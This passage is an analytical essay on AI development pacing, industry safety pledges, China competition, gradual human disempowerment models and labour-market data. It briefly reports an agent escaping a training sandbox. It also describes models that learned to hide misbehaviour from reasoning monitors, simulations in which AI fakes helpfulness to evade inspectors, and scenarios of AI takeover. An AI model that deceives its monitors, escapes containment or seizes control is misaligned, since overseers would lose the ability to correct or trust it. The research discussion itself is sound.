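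How much this wait delays research depends on how much the new model helps. If the new model would make research 20 percent faster, working with the old one for 14 days loses a little over two days. If it would double the speed, the wait loses seven days. If a model could build its successor in a week, adding two weeks would make each generation take three times as long. So the rule delays research little now but would slow recursive self-improvement considerably if it became very fast, which is the rule's purpose. However, Anthropic calls the rule experimental, and the company would be under the most pressure to drop it if self-improvement became that fast.

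The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they credit competition with driving progress, giving people choice and preventing a concentration of power, but conclude that competition alone is not enough. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could move as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

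The post suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. Perplexity is easy to measure, but further training can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity. A company could stay above that minimum while its agents became more dangerous. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, also points out that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

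### Can there be a race to the top?

Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* how one careful company could improve a whole industry through what he calls a race to the top. In this race, companies compete for staff, customers and good press, all of which can reward safety. He stresses that the term does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

Recruitment is his main example. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Companies can also copy safety methods that Anthropic has published, so they don't have to invent their own.

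This mechanism should spread safety practices more easily when they slow research less. A company can make up for a 2 percent slowdown by attracting slightly better researchers, but a 20 percent slowdown is much harder to make up for that way.

The record fits this pattern. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety policies soon after Anthropic, although the British government had also asked companies for such policies before a summit in November 2023. This September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators in, and by the end of the month six companies had signed an accord recommending them. But the costly promise to pause alone did not start a race to the top, and Anthropic itself gave it up.

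Amodei's oldest example is also mixed. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, he said that Anthropic held back the first version of its model Claude for about six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that time, and Google then rushed out its own chatbot. Anthropic's delay could not influence competitors who did not know about it, and they copied the release of ChatGPT, whose success was visible to everyone.

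Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the field by staying ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees but expects the effect to be weaker. Mowshowitz also suspects that some recruits praise a safety practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about what other researchers want.

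The theory leaves out the problem Mowshowitz raises, that better practices at every company are an improvement only if they reduce risk by more than the extra speed increases it. Amodei believes that Anthropic has made AI safer than it would have been if the company did not exist, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Competition has visibly spread some safety practices and weakened others. Amodei himself calls the race to the bottom very real and treats the race to the top as a counterweight.

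### Who gains from a slowdown?

The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists objections to the July statement. Critics saw virtue signalling, naivety about China, and regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. They also complained that companies were asking Washington to stop work the companies could stop themselves.

The charge of regulatory capture has some basis. If every company slows down at once, the leader stays in the lead. Amodei argues in his September essay that coordination would give companies time to work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Audits also cost a small company a larger share of its income than they cost a big one.

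However, some of Amodei's proposals would be odd for a company seeking protection. He wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws than the federal government in most areas, and he does not want compliance with those laws to shield companies from lawsuits. He would also block the training or release of models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety, which would affect the leading companies first. A rule can be useful even when it benefits the company proposing it, as when DuPont supported limits on CFCs because it could sell the replacements. A company's motive for proposing a rule therefore matters less than whether the rule would bind that company.

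The complaint that companies could simply stop is partly right, since Anthropic's delay shows that a company can do more on its own than Leo Gao's comment suggests. But a single company that stopped for good would lose its customers and researchers to rivals, and would prevent only the harm that it would have caused. Competition law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, so companies cannot easily agree to stop together. Amodei notes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Companies therefore have a good reason to ask for a law that slows everyone, but they should still do what they can on their own until it passes.

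Voluntary terms bind a company only as long as it wants them to. Anthropic could lawfully rewrite its policy in February because the policy was its own. The White House accord has a similar weakness. It is only "morally binding", so a company that breaks its word has little to fear beyond bad publicity. The accord could still serve as a draft for a law, or help customers and staff notice a broken promise. Amodei now wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license.

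### The argument from China

President Trump's main argument for speed is that the United States is competing with China. In July 2025 he said that America had started the AI race and was going to win it. In its AI plan, published the same day, his administration argued that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military advantages. In September 2026 he promised not to "stifle" AI. People who share this view fear that if American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, an authoritarian government will have the most powerful systems and the United States will lose the strength to bargain over rules.

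Amodei accepts much of this. He rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay that Chinese companies did not match would use up 23 percent of a six-month lead or 12 percent of a twelve-month one.

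The United States can therefore keep its lead through a delay like Anthropic's, but probably not through many of them in a row. Amodei would like an extra year or two for alignment research, which is longer than the whole lead. To get that much time without falling behind, the United States would have to slow China down or persuade it to slow down too. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and supports bills to tighten controls on advanced chips. Amodei wants both export controls and talks, and welcomes a hotline the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents. Export controls and talks can conflict, because a government may be less willing to cooperate with a rival that is restricting its supply of chips.

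A delay can also help the country that delays. If Chinese spies can copy a model's weights, finishing the model sooner gives it to China sooner. Six weeks spent on protecting the weights could then preserve more of the American lead than six weeks of faster training. Slowing American companies may also slow Chinese companies somewhat, since they learn from American models and research.

Competition with China is least convincing as an explanation for the autumn's releases. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are much closer in capability to one another than to their Chinese rivals, and they compete for many of the same customers, so they can keep racing one another even when the American lead over China is safe. Competition with China is a reason to avoid a pause lasting years, but it does not require any of the three to release a model this month instead of next.

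### Telling restraint from a free delay

A company can announce a delay that puts it at almost no disadvantage. Suppose a training run needs 12 weeks on a company's current chips, and a new data centre will double its computing power in six weeks. If the company starts today, it finishes half the work in six weeks and the other half in three more, nine weeks in total. If it waits for the data centre, training takes six weeks and finishes 12 weeks from now. Waiting six weeks to start therefore delays the model by only three weeks. Meanwhile, the company can use its existing chips to serve paying customers, and if its researchers find a better training method while they wait, the delay may disappear entirely.

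In September, demand for GPT-6 Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui. In that situation, a pause in training can free chips for customers. OpenAI says that its September pause, which followed an agent's escape from a training sandbox, came "at a real competitive cost". That may well be true, since researchers lost time on its most capable models. The company could support the claim by publishing how long the pause lasted, what it did with the chips and how much its next model was delayed.

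Anthropic also chose to delay when it was in a strong position. It had released the highest-scoring model on Epoch AI's index three weeks before the announcement, and had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on November 19. But moving more than 100 skilled people off the work that keeps a company ahead is a serious sacrifice, and it is harder to fake than a late start. It is unclear whether the training run would have been ready to start in November without the delay.

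A delay that requires no sacrifice can still make AI safer if the company uses the time well. The size of the sacrifice matters for predicting what the company will do later, when safety requires a larger one. The most informative delay would be one that a company continued after a rival overtook it, or ended only when outsiders agreed that the safety work was done. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, who could publish the standard for January's training run and report whether the company has met it. If it has not, and OpenAI or Google has taken the lead by then, Anthropic will have to choose between waiting longer and starting anyway.

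## What happens if AI systems no longer depend on people?

Samuel Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would depend on people for their existence. Businesses have also depended on people as workers and buyers, and governments have depended on them as soldiers and taxpayers. Each of these groups could win concessions by refusing to cooperate.

Charles I of England ruled without Parliament for eleven years but had to recall it in 1640 because he needed money to fight the Scots. In 1955 Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, stopped riding the city's segregated buses, and the bus company lost most of its passengers. In 1971, while the United States was drafting men under 21 to fight in Vietnam, it lowered its voting age from 21 to 18. Even a dictatorship needs people to carry out its orders. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, members of an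 elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed.

This power did not rely on anyone's goodwill, but it belonged only to people who could refuse, which enslaved cotton workers could not.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society through many small handovers of work and decisions to AI, without AI ever rebelling. In the paper's account, people keep society working for them partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. But an economy or a state that runs on human work also has to keep its people reasonably healthy, educated and willing, whether or not anyone votes for it. Kulveit and colleagues think the influence people have because their work is needed may matter more than their deliberate acts, and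 that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

Pay for labour has reportedly stayed at around 60 percent of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent. Most people earn money by making things for others, and what they buy determines what firms make. If AI replaces workers, their income goes elsewhere, and firms have less reason to make what those workers want. Competition pushes every firm to replace workers, because AI can work without rest and firms can copy it as soon as they have the computing power. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow wage and safety rules for people but not for AI. Once people expect AI to do a job, fewer of them will spend years learning it, so human skills can decline before AI is good enough to replace them.

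Pay could rise before it collapses. Suppose AI learns to design buildings but cannot wire them. Builders then put up more buildings and compete for electricians, whose pay rises. When robots can do the wiring too, an electrician can charge no more than a robot costs. Kulveit and colleagues sketch the same pattern for the whole economy, with wages growing at first and then collapsing before automation is complete. If they are right, rising wages are poor evidence that people will keep their leverage.

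In the milder of two possible outcomes, people stay rich, perhaps through shares or state payments, but a growing part of the economy serves AI rather than people. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Someone whose income doubles while the price of food and housing quadruples can buy only half as much food and housing, even if entertainment is nearly free.

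Culture has also depended on people. Ideas spread from one person to another, so an idea that ruins everyone who holds it tends to disappear with them. The Shakers, an American religious sect, required celibacy and shrank from several thousand members in the nineteenth century to a handful today. AI systems can also write, recommend and repeat ideas, so a harmful idea could spread without thriving human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted its conversations online, and the posts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, a model from a different company. This did little harm and people did most of the spreading, so it is only weak evidence that culture could continue without people.

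A state that gets its revenue by taxing AI companies has less reason to pay for schools or listen to voters. If its soldiers and police are machines, it doesn't have to worry that they will refuse an order. AI might also draft and interpret laws that few citizens can understand.

Kulveit and colleagues expect these losses to reinforce one another. If workers lose their wages, for example, the government can tax AI and send everyone a payment. But people then depend for their income on a government that no longer needs their taxes, which makes the political problem worse.

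Their closest real comparison is with states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens, but the evidence on these states is mixed. Norway found oil in 1969 and stayed democratic. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that growing oil income did not generally make them less democratic. Oil states also still need people as soldiers, police and officials, so we can't infer from them what would happen in a state that needed nobody.

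*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI will keep progressing without interruption. The argument that people would lose their leverage also requires AI to become better or cheaper than people at nearly everything. If only people could repair power stations, the repair crews would have enormous bargaining power. But that might not help anyone else, since a government could treat a few thousand engineers well and neglect the rest.

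### Could dependence make AI helpful?

Butler was optimistic because he assumed that machines that depend on people will benefit them. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) test this idea with a model in which lineages of AI systems compete. Each copy either helps people, which slows its own growth, or is "self-directed" and uses everything it earns to make more copies. If helpful copies only make people richer in general, every lineage benefits, including those that contribute nothing, and the helpful lineages shrink relative to the others. Helping can survive only if people reward the helpers in particular.

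People can favour helpful AI systems by choosing which ones to repair. Copies that share software and data centres can all fail at once. OpenAI, for instance, ran roughly 10,000 agents at the same time on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. If people restore the helpful copies first after a failure, helping works like insurance, because a helpful copy gives something up in normal times but is restored sooner after a disaster.

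The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates. In 90 percent of periods nothing goes wrong, and the number of self-directed copies doubles while the number of helpful copies grows 1.5-fold. In the other 10 percent, a failure shuts down every copy, and people restore only the helpful ones. The table follows lineages with different mixes of behaviour through nine normal periods followed by one failure.

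| Share of copies that help | Copies after nine normal periods, for each one at the start | Copies after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 512 | 0 |
| 10% | 408 | 41 |
| 40% | 198 | 79 |
| 70% | 91 | 63 |
| 100% | 38 | 38 |

The entirely self-directed lineage is by far the largest until the failure wipes it out, and a lineage in which 40 percent of copies help ends up ahead. If f is the helpful share, a lineage multiplies by 2 − 0.5f in a normal period and by f in a failure. Because growth compounds, selection favours the share with the highest average logarithm of growth, 0.9 ln(2 − 0.5f) + 0.1 ln(f), which peaks at f = 0.4. This happens even if no copy cares about people or foresees the failure.

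However, people have to restore the right copies. If they also restore 10 percent of the self-directed copies by mistake, the favoured share of helpful copies falls to 30 percent. If they restore 20 percent by mistake, it falls to 17.5 percent. If they restore more than about 31 percent, it falls to zero, because self-directed copies then get enough protection without being helpful.

The result also requires copies in the same lineage to behave differently from one another, but copies of one language model often behave alike. Lo and Zhao show that if all of a lineage's copies make the same choice in each period, selection favours either complete helpfulness or none. In the illustration, the switch to none then comes when the share of self-directed copies that people mistakenly restore reaches only about 7.5 percent. The result is also doubtful in practice, because when a service fails, engineers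 usually restore all of it as fast as they can, without checking which copies behaved well.

### How the incentive can disappear

A lineage that can repair itself needs less human help. In the illustration, even if people never make a mistake, the favoured share of helpful copies reaches zero once a lineage's own repair capacity is 44 percent of what people provide. This threshold is lower when failures are rarer or helping slows a copy's growth more. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, where failures happen in 2 percent of periods and helping reduces a copy's growth by 10 percent, the incentive to help disappears once self-repair reaches about 20 percent of human capacity.

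If a lineage can choose between helping people and investing in its own repairs, selection favours whichever gives more protection for the same resources. Helpfulness may therefore disappear abruptly as the technology improves. In the model, it drops to zero as soon as self-repair gives more protection. Growth in the AI population alone can have the same effect. If people can restore a million copies, that is ample for a population of two million but of little use to a population of a billion. If the population can keep growing without people, helpfulness eventually disappears for good.

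People may also stop rewarding helpful systems. Checking how an AI system behaves takes effort, and if checking makes AI more helpful, people who didn't check benefit too. Lo and Zhao find that when everyone shares the benefit equally, people who check do worse than those who don't, and checking dies out. It can survive if the people who check keep enough of the benefit for themselves, but only once enough people take part, because a few people can't change which AI systems succeed. A government could also use taxes to pay for checking, which the model doesn't include.

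The same problem applies to human skills. To restrain AI, people need to be able to manage without it, and maintaining that ability takes resources. As AI failures become rarer, selection in the model favours people who rely more on AI. If failures affect 3 percent of human generations and independence reduces a person's growth by 30 percent, the favoured level of independence is only 10 percent, regardless of how useful a higher level would be for keeping control.

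### When strict penalties backfire

People can also restrain AI directly by limiting the spread of systems they judge to be self-directed. But inspectors make mistakes, and pretending to be helpful may slow a system's growth less than actually helping. In Lo and Zhao's example, inspectors misjudge one system in ten, helping reduces a system's growth by 10 percent, and faking help reduces it by 15 percent. The table shows how many copies each kind of system makes under three penalties, as a share of what it could make without any penalty or loss of growth from helping or faking.

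| Penalty for systems judged self-directed | Openly self-directed | Helpful | Pretending to be helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% fewer copies | 91% | 89% | 85% |
| 30% fewer copies | 73% | 87% | 85% |
| 90% fewer copies | 19% | 82% | 85% |

When the penalty is weak, a system's best strategy is to be openly self-directed. A very harsh penalty favours faking helpfulness, because inspectors sometimes punish helpful systems by mistake. Real helpfulness is the best strategy only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. Better inspection would solve much of this problem. If inspectors misjudged only one system in fifty, even the harshest penalty would favour real helpfulness.

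Lo and Zhao compare this result with a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, who penalised models for misbehaviour that appeared in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but learned to hide it.

Control also has to last. Suppose people make AI helpful by force, then lift the restrictions and stop rewarding helpful systems. If helping reduces a system's growth by 5 percent in each AI generation, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation (25 to 30 years), the ratio of helpful to self-directed systems falls to about 8 percent of its starting value in that time.

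### Enough help to survive?

Selection may favour some helpfulness in AI, but not enough to keep people alive. In the model, helpful AI makes the human population grow and self-directed AI makes it shrink, and both effects grow as AI becomes more abundant. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that had the same starting point and differed only in when failures occurred. In 52 percent of them, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations to sustain people. In the two runs shown in detail, people did well after five failures in the first human generation and declined after one. Failures helped because they slow AI's growth, which gives people time to build up their capacity to reward helpful systems.

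In the model, AI that can't recover from failures without people never drives them to extinction. As the number of people falls, they repair fewer systems, so later failures shrink the AI population until the human population can recover. This partly supports Butler, although people could still suffer badly.

Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, and there is no record of the kind of total failure their model requires. They tried 400,000 combinations of assumptions, and selection favoured enough helpfulness for people to survive in only 2.4 percent of them. The ranges were illustrative, so this figure is not an estimate of the chance of survival. The result also depends partly on the model's assumption that self-directed AI harms people, when many self-directed systems might simply do nothing for them.

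The most useful finding is that ordinary payment works better than repair after failures. With a reward worth 20 percent of normal growth, the 2.4 percent rises to 36.4 percent, and if the extra reward for helping makes up for all the growth lost by helping, selection favours lineages in which every copy helps. AI companies already earn money from customers, so some such incentive exists, but it lasts only as long as people can pay and can tell good service from bad.

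### A single authority

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom describes how competition could eliminate what people value even if intelligence and technology kept advancing. He imagines minds that run on computers and copy themselves. The minds that earn the most can make the most copies. To become more productive, they hand over more of their thinking to specialised software, until no part of the system is conscious, although it still trades and invents.

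In Bostrom's other scenario, the minds remain conscious but lose most of what makes life enjoyable. He suggests that humour, music and play may have lasted in people partly because they signal a capable mind, as a peacock's tail signals good health. An employer who could inspect a digital mind directly would not need such signals, so the lives of these minds might become "non-stop high-intensity drudgery".

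Bostrom argues that under some conditions the only remedy would be a worldwide policy to change what evolution rewards. Enforcing it would require a singleton, his term for a single decision-making power at the highest level, with no rival that could undo the policy. The singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a dominant AI. It might tax beings that exist only to multiply and subsidise those with lives worth living.

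A world government set up to restrain competition could easily be worse than the competition. Suppose every government has a one in five chance of becoming a lasting tyranny. With ten independent governments, the chance that all of them do so is about one in ten million, and people in the bad countries can flee to the good ones or copy them. With a single world government, the chance is one in five. If that government relied on machines for its police and revenue, it would also need nothing from its citizens, so the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be greatest under a government people could not leave.

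A weaker authority would be safer. The Montreal Protocol binds every country, but only on ozone-depleting chemicals, and a similar treaty could cover a few dangerous kinds of AI. But such a treaty would not stop the slow process in Bostrom's scenarios, where the losses come from millions of ordinary business decisions.

### Living as owners

Retired people can live comfortably without working because they own assets, and some critics of gradual disempowerment think humanity could do the same. People own almost all the land, companies and computers today. If AI makes these far more productive, the owners should become richer. They can have AI systems invest for them to avoid being outwitted, and the law would protect their property.

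*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* replies with the example of landowners in the Industrial Revolution. Wealth invested in factories, a new kind of capital, grew much faster than wealth held in land, so industrialists who started with far less soon overtook the landowning class. If a landowner has $1 million that grows by 3 percent a year and an industrialist has $100,000 that grows by 15 percent, the industrialist catches up after 21 years. After 50 years the landowner has $4.4 million, but his share of their combined wealth has fallen from 91 percent to 4 percent.

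The landowner is still rich and could have bought shares in the factory, so the example is a better argument about influence than about poverty. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and says that people can lose it at one level while keeping it at another. A person living on AI dividends might control their own days completely but have no say over the laws. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, even with AI far below superhuman ability.

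Ownership is also very unequal. The richest tenth of American households hold well over four-fifths of household-owned shares, and most people in poor countries own none. A government could spread the gains by giving everyone a stake. Since 1982, Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. But in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. People with only a dividend depend entirely on whoever controls it, because they cannot fall back on a wage as workers who lose their savings can.

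It is harder to say whether property rights would hold. AI systems much more capable than people might together decide to take what people own. A good reply is that each system would then have to worry about stronger systems doing the same to it, so AI systems would have their own reasons to respect property. Human societies do let small, weak groups such as the Amish keep their farms. But strong states have also often taken land from weaker peoples while keeping strict property law among their own citizens, as the United States did with Native Americans, so AI systems could protect their own property without protecting ours.

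### AI that obeys its owners

Another reply, from the debate over Andrew Critch's production web, is that none of this matters much if AI systems do what their owners want, because the owners could tell them to change course. In this view, the real dangers are AI that disobeys and a small group using obedient AI to dominate everyone else.

This objection is strong against any account in which nobody notices the loss until it is complete. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on AI disobeying people. An AI system in a ministry or a company would probably serve the organisation, and competition may leave the people nominally in charge little choice about what the organisation needs. Some leaders might also knowingly accept a deal that makes them rich for life and leaves AI in charge afterwards.

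The British monarchy shows that formal authority can outlast power. The tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but he does not set the rates or decide how to spend it. Critics of the comparison with AI point out that Parliament's supporters beheaded one king and drove out another, and that later monarchs gave way partly because they had learned from those examples. If AI systems could take power only through similar violence, the danger would be a takeover rather than a gradual loss of control, and people would have a chance to see it coming.

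### How much do values cost?

The harm from competition depends on how much it disadvantages what people care about. Suppose a line of helpful AI systems grows 10 percent more slowly than its rivals with each release. After 100 releases, its size relative to theirs will be less than one ten-thousandth of what it was at the start. If it grew only 0.1 percent more slowly, it would still have about 90 percent of its original relative size.

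In 2012, the researcher Carl Shulman used an extreme case to argue that the disadvantage could be almost nothing. Two civilisations race to colonise the universe. One wants to fill it with happy lives, and the other only wants to expand. The first can instruct its probes to start creating happy lives only after the race is over. These instructions take up so little storage that they might slow a probe by one part in a trillion. By the time the rival had travelled 10 billion light years, the first civilisation would be a hundredth of a light year behind.

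Two further points help his argument. Computers can detect and correct copying errors, so the instructions don't have to mutate the way genes do. Because the universe is expanding, only a limited number of galaxies can be reached, so the race ends before a tiny disadvantage can grow large.

This is a good answer to the claim that competition must always destroy values, but it works only for goals that can wait. While a civilisation can put off creating happy lives for a billion years, a company can't wait until it has beaten its competitors to pay its workers or check its AI, because workers need to eat now and checks can't prevent an accident that has already happened. Shulman's colonisers also have to avoid spending everything on defence once the race is over. AI companies therefore need safety measures that take little time or money.

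### A normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and will not soon replace people in most roles. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric power because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and banks to adopt AI slowly for similar reasons, however fast the models improve.

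They also expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI, which means telling it what to do and checking the results. People don't have to be smarter than a system to control it, just as a crane operator doesn't have to be stronger than the crane. Engineers can limit what a system has access to, monitor it and build in automatic cut-offs. On this view, people would keep their leverage because firms would still need them as supervisors.

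Self-driving cars offer some support for this theory. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, later shut the robotaxi business down, while Waymo, a more careful rival, expanded. The theory is less convincing where mistakes are hard to see. If supervising AI slows a firm down without visibly improving its work, rivals that drop their supervisors will win, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. The two sides disagree mainly about whether human supervision will remain profitable.

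### Jobs and pay in 2026

So far, AI has hurt some groups of workers without replacing workers in general. American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers usually lay off more than 1.5 million people a month. Goldman Sachs also estimates that data centre construction has added 319,000 jobs above the earlier trend. The layoff count could overstate AI's effect on jobs if companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or understate it if they use AI instead of hiring people.

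The clearest signs of job trouble are among young people. The Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) finds no discernible fall in total employment there. A Statistics Canada study, which Head Topics reported in November 2026, found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. This suggests a weak job market explains part of the pattern, at least in Canada.

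Call centres are an older test, because chatbots can already do much of the work. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in October 2026 that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. These workers were still employable but had lost some bargaining power.

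The figures on income look worse for workers. The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of American national income in the third quarter, and that 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This measure excludes self-employed earnings, which is partly why it is lower than the 60 percent that Kulveit and colleagues cite. The share was around 58 percent in 1970, so most of the decline happened before AI could have caused it. AI has also not yet produced an unusual surge in productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour had risen 2.1 percent in a year, at the low end of its recent range.

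These figures fit the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe better than a sudden replacement of workers, but they don't rule out a scenario where wages hold up until shortly before they collapse. The American federal government gets about four-fifths of its revenue from income and payroll taxes, so it still depends heavily on its people. Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and recording how many major corporate decisions AI makes, so that people can notice they are losing leverage while they still have enough to respond.
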